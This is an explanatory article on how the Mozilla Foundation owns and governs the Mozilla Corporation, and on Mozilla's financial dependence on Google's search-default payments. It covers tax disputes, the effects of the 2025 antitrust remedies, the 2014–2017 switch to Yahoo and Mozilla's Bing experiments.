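# Mozilla's foundation-owned company and its dependence on Google: a precedent for mission-bound technology firms

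## What is Mozilla, and how does a foundation come to own a company?

Mozilla is a group of organisations best known for Firefox, a free web browser. The Mozilla Foundation (the Foundation), a Californian non-profit founded in 2003, heads the group. It owns all of the Mozilla Corporation (the Corporation), a taxable company that has made Firefox since August 2005. The Corporation has no outside investors, but for most of its history it has earned more than half of its income from one customer, usually Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Several AI developers now combine a stated public mission with reliance on one large partner for money or computing power. Mozilla has had a similar combination for more than twenty years, and its accounts and founding documents are public.

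### From Netscape's code to Firefox

The Mozilla project began in 1998, when the software company Netscape made the source code of Communicator, its package of internet programs, open source, which meant that anyone could read, change and reuse it. Both volunteers and programmers whose employers paid them to contribute joined the work. Frank Hecker helped bring about the release while working at Netscape. In *The Mozilla Foundation reorganization*, Hecker (2005) pointed out that a profit-seeking company had started the project for its own business reasons. By this account, Mozilla had long had to balance commercial and public aims and had done so fairly well.

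In July 2003 the Foundation became the project's legal home, with the task of providing organisation, legal support and money. The purpose in its articles of incorporation (the document that creates a company or non-profit) is quite narrow. *The Many Meanings of Non-Profit* (Baker, 2007) quotes it as promoting the development, public availability and adoption of Mozilla's open-source browsing and internet software. Mitchell Baker, who had led the project for years under the title Chief Lizard Wrangler, was the Foundation's first president.

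Firefox followed in 2004 and sharply increased Mozilla's revenue within about a year. Baker (2007), in *The Mozilla Foundation Achieving Sustainability*, put revenue at $2.4 million in 2003, $5.8 million in 2004 and $52.9 million in 2005. When the Mozilla Foundation (2005) announced the new company on 3 August 2005, people had downloaded Firefox more than 75 million times and its share of worldwide use was close to 10%.

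### How a free browser earns money

A browser is a program that fetches and displays web pages. Its browser engine turns a page's code into text, pictures and buttons on a screen. Mozilla's engine is called Gecko. Users pay nothing for the browser or its engine, and Mozilla's income comes from the browser's search box.

When someone types a query into that box, the browser sends it to a search engine. The search default is the engine the browser uses unless the user picks another. If a Firefox user searches for cheap flights and clicks an advertisement on the results page, the advertiser pays the search company for the click. The search company then pays Mozilla an agreed percentage, called the revenue share, which Mozilla records as royalties.

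The Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2006) lists $50.5 million in search royalties for 2005 and just under half a million dollars in donations. That year the whole organisation spent $8.2 million before tax, and one contract supplied about 95% of its revenue. According to the notes, the search company calculated what it owed from its own records of activity, and Mozilla booked the amounts it received.

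### Why the Foundation set up a taxable company

The Foundation is exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers organisations that operate exclusively for charitable, educational, scientific and similar purposes. Baker described a charity as giving up flexibility in return for tax exemption, because its actions must further its exempt purpose and the rules limit what it may do, especially to raise revenue.

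Those limits are reasonably well known for a museum or a university, but Baker explained in an August 2005 post that nobody had settled how they applied to a charity that distributes consumer software to tens of millions of people. The Foundation could not easily tell which relationships with commercial firms were proper, how to structure them, or how it was allowed to earn money. Firefox's success was also bringing more commercial offers. A taxable subsidiary, which a charity owns but which pays ordinary corporate tax, could legally act with more freedom. Baker's condition was that the Corporation would use this freedom only for deals that served the Foundation's goals.

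Hecker, who had chaired the committee advising the Foundation's board on the change, argued against two obvious alternatives. The first was an ordinary commercial spin-off, which could have raised money but without any guarantee that the money would serve the project's public purpose. This mattered because unpaid contributors had helped create the value that the spin-off would sell. The second was to turn down all business income. That would have avoided the problem, but Hecker wanted the income to pay a core staff for testing, documentation and design as well as code. Some contributors were not reassured. A trade-press report of the time, CRN's *Mozilla Creates For-Profit Unit But Says It's Not 'Selling Out'*, quoted a complaint on the independent site MozillaZine that those in charge of other people's work were making strange moves without discussion.

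The idea of a subsidiary probably predates the boom in search income. The Mozilla Foundation's published application for tax exemption has an exhibit labelled "taxable subsidiary", and the Foundation received its provisional exemption in July 2004, some months before Firefox 1.0.

Most of the organisation moved to the Corporation. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* on the reorganisation, the Corporation started with about 36 employees and the Foundation kept three. The Corporation took over making and distributing Firefox and the email program Thunderbird. The Foundation continued to oversee the open-source project and its rules.

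The new structure gave Mozilla the freedom to trade, but it also meant paying tax. The Corporation owed $7.6 million in income tax for 2005, after less than five months of business. In 2012 the group's tax charge was $33.8 million, roughly a third of its $102.4 million surplus, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for that year.

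### The dispute over the search income of 2004 and 2005

Until August 2005 the Foundation itself held the search contracts, which left open whether it owed tax on the payments. A charity pays tax on income from a business unrelated to its charitable purpose, and the Foundation accepted that it owed this tax on commissions from the retailer Amazon. Royalties are exempt, so the answer depended on whether the search payments were royalties or income from an unrelated business.

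The Foundation's lawyers concluded that the main contract produced royalties. But the Foundation disclosed in its 2005 accounts that there was no direct legal authority on such payments to a non-profit. A new accounting rule required management to judge whether the tax authority would more likely than not accept its position, and management could not conclude that it would. The Foundation therefore set aside $13.25 million for a possible tax bill, equal to a quarter of Mozilla's total assets at the end of 2005.

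According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2012), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began examining the Foundation's 2004 and 2005 tax years in late 2007 and added 2006 and 2007 in early 2009. It accepted the returns for the two later years as filed but challenged the treatment of search revenue in 2004 and 2005. In April 2012 the Foundation received the official letter setting out a settlement of $1.5 million, which it paid on 29 June. The settlement was less than a tenth of the $16 million the Foundation had at one point set aside.

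The Foundation's status as a public charity was also at stake in the same years, because it was provisional until the end of 2007. To keep it, the Foundation had to show that it drew enough support from the public. If it had failed, it would have become a private foundation, subject to a 2% tax on its net investment income. In May 2011 the IRS confirmed the Foundation's returns for all four years and its classification as a public charity.

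The size of the settlement suggests that the IRS thought its case was weak, or at least did not want to test it. The settlement did not decide whether a charity may take this kind of search income free of tax, so the question was as unclear in 2012 as it had been in 2005. It no longer mattered to Mozilla, because the income now went to a company that paid tax on its profits anyway. If the contracts had stayed with the Foundation, the tax status of each later year's income would have been in doubt too, and that income was growing fast.

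### Who appoints whom

The Corporation was originally named M.F. Technologies. The Mozilla Foundation's *Articles of Incorporation of M. F. Technologies* (2005) limits it to 1,000 shares, all of one class. It therefore has none of the special shares with extra votes or vetoes that founders and investors in technology companies often hold, and the Foundation, as the sole shareholder, has every vote.

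The company's bylaws, its internal rules, set out what those votes can do. Under the Mozilla Foundation's *Bylaws of M.F. Technologies*, the shareholder elects the directors each year, can remove any or all of them without having to show misconduct or other cause, and can rewrite the bylaws. As the only shareholder, the Foundation can act by written consent without holding a meeting. It used this control early on. The Mozilla Foundation's *Amendment No. 1 to Bylaws of Mozilla Corporation* (2006) records its vote that October to change the section on the number and terms of directors.

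The Corporation's own board is responsible for running the business. It appoints the president and other officers and can dismiss them at any time. To change the chief executive, the Foundation would have to persuade the Corporation's directors or replace them.

This distance has a basis in tax law as well as in the bylaws. Baker quoted a 1986 IRS training text on charities that own taxable companies. If the company is in reality an "arm, agent, or integral part of the parent", the IRS may treat its commercial activities as the charity's, which puts the charity's exemption at risk. According to the text, evidence could include the parent taking part in day-to-day management, the subsidiary's board lacking independence, or the two doing business with each other on terms that unconnected parties would not accept. The IRS would need clear and convincing proof, which the text calls a considerable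 burden. Even so, a foundation that wants to keep its exemption has good reason not to manage its company too closely.

The Foundation and the Corporation were separate institutions, but their leadership overlapped. In August 2005 the Foundation's board, which chose and could remove the Corporation's directors, consisted of Mitch Kapor, Brian Behlendorf, Joichi Ito, Baker and Brendan Eich. Baker was also the Corporation's president and one of its three directors, and Eich was its chief technical officer. This overlap is unsurprising in a small project that had just split in two, and it presumably helped the two organizations work together. It also meant that two of the five people supervising the Corporation on the Foundation's behalf were the Corporation's own executives.

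Nobody sits above the Foundation's board. Many non-profits have members who vote, much as shareholders do in a company, but the Foundation has none, so its directors choose their own successors. *Mozilla Foundation has no members*, a post on the personal blog hacktivis.me, transcribes the bylaw that gives all the Foundation's powers to its directors. It complains that regular contributors to the code have no say, which is accurate. The public relies on charity law and on the directors' choice of successors for protection.

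### The mission on paper

The Corporation's articles permit any lawful business except banking, trust business and certain licensed professions. The mission appears only in the bylaws, which state that the company's primary purpose is to advance the Foundation's objectives of "promoting choice and innovation on the Internet". Bylaws are easier to change than articles. The Foundation can amend them, and the Corporation's own board can too in most respects, although the Foundation could reverse the board's change and remove the directors who made it. The strength of the purpose clause therefore depends largely on the Foundation's willingness to enforce it.

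The fuller statement of the mission is the Mozilla Manifesto, a set of public principles about keeping the internet open and accessible to all. The Mozilla Foundation's *About the Mozilla Corporation* says the Manifesto guides the Corporation. *Financing an Open Internet*, an account of Mozilla's finances by two of its senior executives, Muhlheim and Plohman, describes all the Mozilla organisations as committed to the Manifesto's values, with the aim that everyone can "shape, enjoy, and trust AI". The mission has widened a good deal since the articles of 2003, which were about browsing software, and it was up to Mozilla's own leaders to decide how far.

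### No shares for investors or staff

Hecker said that the Corporation would have no external investors, that employees would get no stock or options, and that the company could never be listed on the stock market or sold. These restrictions follow from the Corporation's purpose. Baker wrote that it did not exist to give anyone a return on investment, which shareholders generally want. An employee with options also gains personally if the company is sold, whatever becomes of its mission.

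The documents are less categorical than Hecker. Neither the articles nor the original bylaws prohibit the Foundation from selling its shares. The constraints are the Foundation's own policy and the rule that a Californian public-benefit non-profit must devote its property to charitable purposes, including the proceeds of any sale. These constraints make it hard for anyone to get rich from Firefox, but they do not guarantee that the Foundation will always own the company.

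The Corporation had no shares to offer staff, so it had to reward them in other ways. In 2013 it set up a long-term incentive plan, and a committee of its board approves the recipients and the amount each year. The plan cost about $2.9 million in its first year, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2014).

### How money reaches the Foundation

The Foundation owns the Mozilla name and trademarks, and the Corporation pays for a licence to use them. For years the annual fee was a token $10,000. In 2012 the Corporation paid the Foundation a dividend of $2.5 million, and its board agreed to a new licence. This took effect on 19 December and set the fee at 2% of the annual net revenue connected with the trademarks, less approved expenses. The first payment under the new terms, in 2013, was $6.1 million.

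By 2023 the flow was much larger. Muhlheim and Plohman report that the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and other Mozilla entities. These are separate from the search royalties that the Corporation receives, though the search money pays for most of them. The Foundation also took in $7.8 million that year from donations, grants and government funding. It spent $26 million on its programmes, which included fellowships, grants, campaigns and research on technology and society.

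Royalties thus made up about 70% of those two sources of income combined. They give the Foundation a budget for work that no donor has to approve. They also give it a stake in the Corporation's revenue, and so indirectly in the search contract. A decision that lost the Corporation its main customer would also reduce funding for the Foundation's own programmes.

Mozilla has since added other organizations. MZLA Technologies maintains Thunderbird and relies largely on users' donations, which came to $8.6 million in 2023. Mozilla Ventures, created in 2022 with a $35 million fund, invests in young companies whose aims fit the Manifesto. Mozilla.ai, launched in March 2023 with a $30 million commitment, develops open-source AI.

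### The limits of an owner's power

As sole owner, the Foundation can refuse any offer to buy the company. It can choose directors who will give up profit for the mission, and there are no minority shareholders to object or sue. It can also leave a surplus in the business, whereas outside investors might have pressed for dividends.

The Foundation can replace every director of the Corporation, but it cannot make a search company renew its contract, keep the same revenue share, or continue to consider Firefox's users worth paying for. Nor can it make people use Firefox, and without their searches there is no search revenue to share.

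The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla 2006 Financial FAQ* addressed what would happen when Mozilla's contract with Google, then the source of over 85% of revenue, ended in November 2008. It said Mozilla might continue with Google or look for another partner, and had significant retained earnings to give it flexibility. Foundation ownership had helped Mozilla build those savings, since there were no investors to pay, but Google could still decide not to renew.

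## How much of Mozilla's money came from Google, and on what terms?

In 2024 Google paid Mozilla an estimated $486 million to be Firefox's default search engine, roughly 71% of the group's $680.4 million revenue. For most of Mozilla's history, each contract ran for several years, but a US court has now limited such deals to one year. At its 2024 rate of spending, Mozilla's savings would last about three years without Google's money.

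### Revenue, spending and savings since 2005

The Foundation publishes consolidated accounts, which combine its own figures with those of the Corporation and the smaller Mozilla companies. The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the accounts for 2023, and the others from the accounts for 2005 and 2024.

| Year | Total revenue | Royalties | Royalties as share of revenue | Expenses before tax | Cash and investments |
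|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 52.9 | 50.5 | 95% | 8.2 | about 53 (all assets) |
| 2022 | 593.5 | 510.4 | 86% | 425.2 | 1,144.9 |
| 2023 | 653.0 | 494.9 | 76% | 496.7 | 1,270.2 |
| 2024 | 680.4 | 498.2 | 73% | 588 | 1,330 |

Revenue was $66.8 million in 2006 and expenses were $19.8 million, according to the Wikipedia article *Mozilla Corporation*. The 2% trademark fee was $6.1 million in 2013, which implies at least $305 million of revenue connected with the Mozilla name. Royalties alone were $527.6 million in 2021, according to the Mozilla Foundation's accounts for 2022.

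Royalties fell in 2022 and 2023, then recovered by less than 1% in 2024. Total revenue still rose because Mozilla earned more on its investments. In 2023, royalties fell by $15.5 million and revenue from subscriptions and advertising fell by $10.9 million, but investments went from a loss of $9.7 million to a profit of $71.4 million, counting interest, dividends, gains and losses. In 2024, investment income was $95 million, making it Mozilla's second-largest source of revenue after search, ahead of the roughly $67 million from subscriptions, advertising and other sales.

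Royalties fell from 86% of Mozilla's revenue to 73% in two years because Mozilla was earning a better return on its savings. It had not found new customers to take Google's place, and most of those savings had come from search income.

Mozilla's spending has also grown faster than its revenue. It spent about 16 cents of each dollar it received in 2005, 72 cents in 2022 and 86 cents in 2024. Without investment income, its 2024 revenue, including Google's payments, would have been about $585 million, slightly less than the $588 million it spent.

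### The customer that the accounts leave unnamed

Mozilla disclosed that in 2024 one customer supplied about 86% of its revenue from contracts with customers. It does not name that customer in these accounts.

The name comes from other documents, such as the financial FAQ for 2006. Mozilla (2025) gave a fuller history in a brief to the court hearing the US government's search case against Google. Google was the default search engine in Firefox from 2004 to 2014. Yahoo then held that position in the United States until 2017, when Mozilla went back to Google. Google was therefore the main payer in every year in the table.

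Google paid Mozilla about $486 million in 2024, calculated as 86% of Mozilla's roughly $565 million in revenue from contracts with customers. That category covers sales, including search royalties, but excludes donations and investment returns. Royalties from all sources were $498.2 million, so if everything Google paid counted as royalties, all other companies together paid only about $12 million in royalties.

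### Why published percentages differ

Several percentages for Mozilla's dependence are in circulation. Most of the differences arise because they are shares of different totals.

| Percentage | Year | Whose payments | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2005 | One search contract | All revenue |
| 85% | 2006 | Google | All revenue |
| 86% | 2024 | Largest customer | Revenue from customer contracts |
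| 73% | 2024 | Everyone who pays royalties | All revenue |
| 71% | 2024 | Largest customer | All revenue |
| 85% | 2025 | Google | The Corporation's US revenue |

The 86% and 71% figures for 2024 both refer to the same $486 million. The 86% figure better measures how much Mozilla's business depends on one buyer, while the 71% figure better shows how much of the budget would disappear if that buyer left, since investment income would continue for a while.

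The 85% for 2025 comes from the testimony of Eric Muhlheim, the Corporation's chief financial officer, which has been reported in two ways. The trade publication PYMNTS reported that Firefox brings in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of that amount comes from Google. Taken literally, this would make Google's share of all revenue about 77%. In its brief, however, Mozilla cited Muhlheim's testimony to show that a ban on Google's payments would remove about 85% of its annual revenue in the United States. The brief is probably more reliable, because Mozilla's lawyers wrote it working from the transcript. Neither version is directly comparable with the accounts, which cover the whole group worldwide.

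Mozilla's *Investing in a rebel alliance* (2025) puts "Firefox related income" in 2024 at $658.5 million, which would be 97% of the group's revenue. That is $93.5 million more than Mozilla earned from all its customers, so the figure must include something besides sales. The difference is close to the year's $95 million of investment income, so Mozilla presumably counted the returns on money that Firefox had earned in earlier years.

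### What Google buys

Google has revenue-share contracts with both Apple and Mozilla, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search*. Mozilla's contract covered every place in Firefox where a US user can start a search. Because Google pays a percentage of revenue, Mozilla's income depends on how many people use Firefox, how often they search and how much advertisers pay to reach them. Desktop search brings in about 80% of the Corporation's US revenue.

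The contract allows Mozilla to offer other search engines. Mozilla has always preinstalled several alternatives and let users switch. Baker testified that Mozilla insisted from the start on a non-exclusive deal and on honouring users' choices, and that Google was the company most willing to accept those conditions. Mozilla is still adding alternatives. In August 2026 it built Startpage, a private search engine based in the Netherlands, into desktop Firefox in Germany, France, Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026), in *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*, reported that Firefox users were already running more than a billion Startpage searches a year, although they had needed an extension or a manual setting. Startpage became a menu option, and users kept their existing search engine unless they changed it.

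In the antitrust case, Judge Amit Mehta nevertheless classed the contract as exclusive. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) restates an earlier finding that Google's agreements with Apple and Mozilla were exclusive insofar as they made Google the default "out of the box". Mozilla and the court used the word differently. A browser can list many search engines but have only one default at each search point, and Google had bought that position. Mozilla kept the right to list and promote other search engines.

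Mozilla depends on Google more than Google depends on Mozilla. Mozilla pointed out in its brief that all of Google's agreements with independent browser developers, meaning those without an operating system or devices of their own, account for 2.3% of Google's US search traffic. Tasneem Chipty, an economist who testified for the government side, estimated that ending payments to those developers would move only 0.6% of Google's market share to other search engines. Mozilla used these numbers to argue that the court should exempt it from the proposed remedy that would ban Google from paying companies to distribute its search engine. The numbers also suggest that Mozilla had a weak bargaining position, because losing the Firefox default would barely affect Google's traffic but would eliminate most of Mozilla's revenue. Mozilla's leverage was the possibility that a rival such as Microsoft would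 bid to be the default instead.

### From renewal every few years to renewal every year

Mozilla's early contract with Google was due to end in 2008, but Google remained the default search engine for six more years. Mozilla returned to Google from Yahoo in 2017, extended the contract in 2020, and has kept renewing it. Mozilla said that its users prefer Google and that Google offers the best rates.

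The accounts list royalties by year, not by contract, so they do not show how much any one renewal was worth. From 2021 to 2024, the four full years after the 2020 extension, Mozilla received about $2.03 billion in royalties, an average of $508 million a year. Nearly all the 2024 royalties came from Google, and the same is probably true of the other three years.

In December 2025 Mehta ruled that any agreement making Google the default must end within one year of starting. Google had asked to keep multi-year contracts that partners could leave each year without a fee. The government replied that Google could still discourage partners from leaving, for instance by raising its payments each year they stayed. Mehta sided with the government. The trial evidence had shown "no meaningful competitive rebidding", and partners had usually renewed without seriously considering anyone else. Mozilla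 fits that description less well than most partners, since it had once left Google for Yahoo.

Under a second change, Google may no longer make its payment for one search point depend on being the default at another. Mozilla could, for example, make a different search engine the default in Firefox's private browsing windows and still collect Google's payments for searches from the ordinary address bar.

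Mehta expected yearly contracts to give partners some of the bargaining power they had lacked. For Mozilla, that will depend on whether anyone else bids. Rivals will know when each contract ends and can prepare an offer, but Google can also lower its own every year. Mozilla can no longer count on search income beyond a year, although browser development must be planned much further ahead. Mehta refused to ban the payments altogether because he expected a ban to harm third parties, so Google may still pay Mozilla but is not required to.

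The rules may change again because both Google and the government have appealed. They took effect in February 2026, according to *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, a statement from Economic Liberties, a campaign group that wants tougher rules. Google had already appealed by then, as Mulholland (2026) announced for the company in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*. The appeals court had not yet set a date for argument when the government filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) in October. MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026) reported in August that Mozilla had warned it might have to leave the browser market if the payments stopped.

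### How long the savings would last

If Google's payments had stopped worldwide at the end of 2024 and nothing else had changed, Mozilla's yearly revenue would have dropped from $680.4 million to about $194 million. With spending still at $588 million, Mozilla would have had a deficit of about $394 million a year, which its $1.33 billion in cash and investments would have covered for about 3.4 years.

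This is an illustration, not a forecast, and some of its assumptions are optimistic. The $194 million includes $95 million of investment income, which would shrink as Mozilla sold its investments to cover its costs. If that income fell in proportion to the balance, the money would last about three years. Spending is also rising. At the roughly $650 million Mozilla planned to spend in 2026, the simple calculation gives 2.9 years instead of 3.4.

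The savings total combines the Foundation's money with that of the Corporation and the other Mozilla companies, and the Foundation would have to decide how much of its own to put into Firefox. Some assets might be slow to sell, but at the end of 2023 only $21.2 million was in stakes in young technology companies and similar holdings without a ready market. The remaining investments, worth nearly $1 billion, were mostly easier to sell, although they included some alternative assets, which often take longer to turn into cash. Market prices could also fall just when Mozilla needed to sell.

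Mozilla says it has about $1.4 billion in reserves. This figure is probably its net assets, or what it owns minus what it owes. Net assets were $1.336 billion at the end of 2023, and the 2024 surplus would have brought them to a little over $1.4 billion before tax. But net assets include items that Mozilla cannot spend. At the end of 2023, these included $78.3 million of deferred taxes, which may reduce future tax bills, and $28.6 million of goodwill, the amount Mozilla had paid for businesses above the value of their identifiable assets.

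Other assumptions make the calculation too pessimistic. Mozilla would surely cut spending long before the money ran out. Salaries and benefits made up two thirds of its budget in 2023, so large savings would mean losing staff, including some of the people who build Firefox. Muhlheim told the court that such cuts could drive users away and reduce income further.

Mozilla would also look for another search partner. After Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024, Mozilla spent five months estimating what it would earn with Microsoft's Bing as the default. It concluded that its search revenue from US desktop users would fall over three years, but the amount is redacted in the public copy of its brief. Mozilla expected the true loss to be larger, partly because Microsoft would probably pay less if it no longer had to outbid Google. Mozilla was arguing against the payment ban, so it had an interest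 in finding a large loss, but it says the government never challenged the method or the findings.

If a new partner paid half as much as Google, the yearly gap would fall from $394 million to about $151 million, and the $1.33 billion in savings would last almost nine years. To close the gap at 2024 levels of spending, the partner would have to pay about 81% of what Google did.

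## What happened when Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo?

In December 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox in the United States, under a five-year contract. It ended the contract after three years and went back to Google. During those three years, users sent most of their Firefox searches to Google anyway, and some stopped using the browser. Mozilla kept its income because Yahoo had guaranteed a minimum payment. This is the only time Mozilla has changed its main payer, so it is the best evidence of whether Mozilla could do without Google.

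### Why Mozilla left Google

Google's contract came up for renewal in 2014, and Mozilla compared offers. On 4 November Dixon-Thayer (2014), a Mozilla executive, emailed the chief executive, Chris Beard, slides for the board. They listed Google's advantages as its popularity with users, the quality of its search worldwide and a three-year offer with its highest revenue share to date. But Google guaranteed no minimum, so income could fall below Mozilla's projections. The slides also listed dependency on Google and support for its dominance as drawbacks for the mission.

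Yahoo offered a high guarantee, a five-year term, independence from Google and a chance to "level the playing field in search". The slides also listed the risks. Users did not prefer Yahoo's search, Yahoo had little presence abroad, Mozilla would have few options if the deal failed, and Google might "become more aggressive in targeting Mozilla".

Mozilla publicly stressed its mission. Its announcement of 19 November, *New Search Strategy for Firefox*, gave choice and independence as the main considerations and said that every offer had improved financial terms. This fits the slides, which show that Google's revenue share was its best yet, so a poor offer from Google did not force Mozilla out. But a guarantee is valuable to a company with one main customer, and the slides do not show whether the money or the mission mattered more.

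The break with Google was also only partial. Mozilla gave up its single worldwide default and chose search engines country by country. Yandex became the default in Russia, and Baidu remained the default in China. Google was still one of Firefox's built-in search engines, and it continued to supply Firefox's location service and Safe Browsing, which warns users about dangerous sites.

### What Yahoo agreed to pay

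According to BloombergQuint, Yahoo promised Mozilla about $375 million a year for five years, or nearly $1.9 billion in all. In the public copy of the board slides, Mozilla's revenue projections for the Google offer are blacked out.

The contract also protected Mozilla if someone bought Yahoo, though reports differed on how. Fortune (2016), citing the technology site Recode, reported that Mozilla could leave just by saying it did not want to work with the new owner, who would still owe it $375 million a year through 2019. BloombergQuint's unnamed source described a stricter test, in which Mozilla had to show that the change of owner had damaged its brand and its users' search experience.

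Reports also disagreed about the amount. Kim wrote in *That Yahoo-Mozilla deal isn't as horrible as we thought it was* that the New York Times had found that the buyer would owe only the difference between $375 million and whatever Mozilla's next partner paid. TechCentral.ie's *Verizon must pay even if Mozilla walks from Yahoo search deal* (2016) reported that Marissa Mayer, Yahoo's chief executive, had also spoken of partial payments.

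Mozilla's motives for leaving depend on how much the buyer owed. If the buyer owed the full amount, Mozilla could collect from two search companies at once and had a large incentive to leave as soon as someone bought Yahoo. If the buyer owed only the difference between $375 million and the next partner's payment, the clause guaranteed Mozilla a minimum income, and Mozilla would gain from leaving only if the next partner paid more than $375 million or served its users better.

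### What Firefox users did

Reuters' *Yahoo to replace Google as default U.S. Firefox search engine* (2014) reported that the new default covered desktop and mobile devices. The Next Web noted that Mozilla had not made clear whether it would move existing users to Yahoo automatically or ask them first. Either way, they could change back in Firefox's settings.

Mozilla expected users to like a redesigned Yahoo. Two days before the announcement, Petitt (2014), a Mozilla employee, wrote to Baker that Firefox users would get a dramatically different version of Yahoo and that this was a precondition of the deal. The new version would draw on sites such as Yelp and TripAdvisor for some searches. Yahoo would also honour Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites not to follow people's activity.

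The switch to Yahoo went badly. Muhlheim testified in 2025 that Mozilla found "almost immediately" that users disliked Yahoo's search. According to Muhlheim, users complained and switched to other search engines, search volumes fell, and finally people began to leave Firefox. The testimony quoted in Mozilla's court brief includes no figures for these losses, and Mozilla had a reason to describe the Yahoo years as a disaster because it opposed the payment ban.

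An internal email that Mozilla (2023) had to disclose for the antitrust case supports the complaint about quality. In it, an employee wrote that everyone agreed "the experience is worse than it was". The employee planned to show Yahoo how its search had changed since launch and where it differed from the agreement, and to ask for a return to what the two companies had intended in December. So users were probably reacting partly to Yahoo letting its search get worse after launch, rather than simply rejecting any alternative to Google.

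The best figure for how users behaved comes from Google's *Defendant's Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), which puts Google's share of Firefox queries at nearly 70% while Yahoo was the default. The filing adds that this figure understates the move back to Google because it excludes people who switched to another browser, such as Google's Chrome, and searched there.

Mozilla probably earned nothing from searches by American Firefox users who changed their default back to Google. Google said in its filing that it consistently declines to share revenue where it is not the default, because it is paying for the extra searches that the default position brings. Google could therefore keep all the income when these users clicked on advertisements. Under an ordinary revenue share, Mozilla would have taken that loss, but Yahoo's guarantee passed most of the risk to Yahoo. Mozilla said in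 its brief that the effects were potentially "ruinous" without the guarantee.

The loss of users is harder to attribute to Yahoo, because Chrome was already overtaking Firefox. The Christian Science Monitor's *Firefox switches to Yahoo as its default search engine. Should Google care?* cited browser shares from StatCounter, which are based on page views. In 2011 Firefox had more than 25% and Chrome 18%. By October 2014, before the switch, Chrome had 41%, more than twice Firefox's share. Google also fought back, a possibility raised in the board slides. WinBuzzer (2017) reported that Google put messages in its search results to win over Firefox users. Some people would surely have left Firefox between 2014 and 2017 regardless of its default search engine, and the public evidence does not separate them from those who left because of Yahoo.

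### The return to Google

The telecoms company Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017 and put it into a new subsidiary, Oath. Mozilla (2017) says it spent several months seeking assurances from Yahoo and its buyers about search quality. Mozilla then ended the contract in a letter dated 10 November, according to ZDNet's *Mozilla countersues Yahoo Holdings and Oath*. Google became the default again in the United States, Canada, Hong Kong and Taiwan (JD Journal, 2017). Google had remained Mozilla's partner in other countries.

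Oath said it was surprised. On 1 December Yahoo and Oath sued in Santa Clara County, California, claiming that Mozilla had no right to terminate the contract, and Yahoo demanded to be restored as the default. Mozilla countersued four days later for breach of contract. VentureBeat (2017) estimated that Mozilla could be claiming around $750 million, two years of the guarantee, on top of what Google was now paying it.

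Mozilla publicly cited its brand, the quality of web search and its users' wider experience. Those reasons are close to the conditions under which BloombergQuint had reported that Mozilla could leave and still be paid. The statement was therefore a legal position as well as an explanation, although the email about Yahoo's declining service suggests that the complaint was sincere.

Baker testified that Firefox's search traffic and revenue rose again after the return to Google. One would expect this if users preferred Google, but Mozilla had also just released Firefox Quantum, a new version of the browser, which may explain part of the increase. Mozilla later concluded, in an internal document quoted in its brief, that the risk it took in 2014 "harmed Firefox and left Mozilla in a weaker position".

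### Mozilla's tests of Bing

In 2016 and 2017, before leaving Yahoo, Mozilla tested Microsoft's Bing, the most likely replacement for Google, as the default for some users. Those users searched much less through Firefox, and Mozilla concluded that it would miss its revenue targets if it made Bing the default for everyone.

It ran a similar experiment in 2021 and 2022. Mehta's 2024 opinion, which Mozilla's brief quotes, gives the results:

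| What users did after Mozilla made Bing their default | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Kept Bing | 64.5% |
| Changed to Google | 26% |
| Changed to another search engine | 9% |

Of the users who abandoned Bing, 65% did so within the first day. Most users stayed, but they accounted for far fewer searches and ad clicks than those who went back to Google. According to Google's filing, Bing handled less than 22% of the searches made by the test's users in English-speaking markets.

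Most of a browser's users can therefore keep the default search engine while most searches go elsewhere, because the people who search most are the most likely to switch. Mozilla earns money from searches and clicks, so the 22% figure is a better guide to its likely income than the 64.5% figure.

Mozilla's five-month projection after the 2024 ruling predicted the same pattern, with many users switching away from Bing and the rest searching less and generating less revenue per search. The size of the projected loss is redacted, so outsiders cannot check whether it matches the experiments.

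Some of Mozilla's assumptions are visible. It left out revenue from mobile devices and other countries, and it assumed that Microsoft would keep paying the same revenue share. Mozilla warned that Microsoft would actually pay less, but that warning applies only if Google's payments are banned. If Mozilla chose Bing while Google could still bid, Microsoft would have less power to reduce its payments.

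### Do users prefer Google, or did Google buy its lead?

Mozilla and Google both conclude from this that Firefox users prefer Google because its search is better. Google's lawyers used the years when Yahoo was Firefox's default to argue that defaults are weak. Michael Whinston, an economist for the government side, had estimated that even a much better rival could win at most a third of searches where another search engine was the default. Google had won more than twice that share on Firefox. Google also objected that Whinston had relied on forecasts, including worst-case ones, of what would happen if Apple switched to Bing.

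No major US computer or phone comes with Firefox installed, though, so nearly all Firefox users had already chosen and downloaded a browser. They are probably more willing than most people to change a search setting. The Firefox result is good evidence about Mozilla's own users but weaker evidence about people who use whatever browser came with their phone.

The government accepted that Google's search was better. Its own economist, Chipty, testified that Google had been the best search engine for the last 20 years. But the Department of Justice disputed the reason, arguing in its *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) that Google's contracts kept rivals from reaching the scale they needed and that this directly lowered the rivals' quality.

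The argument is that a search engine with more users has more data with which to improve. Each search leaves a record of what someone typed and which results they clicked. The engine can use these records to decide which pages to collect, work out what people mean and rank the results. Better results attract still more users, and the engine earns more from advertising, which helps it pay for the next default. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because rivals need defaults to improve but must already be good to win them. A ban on Google's payments was meant to break this cycle.

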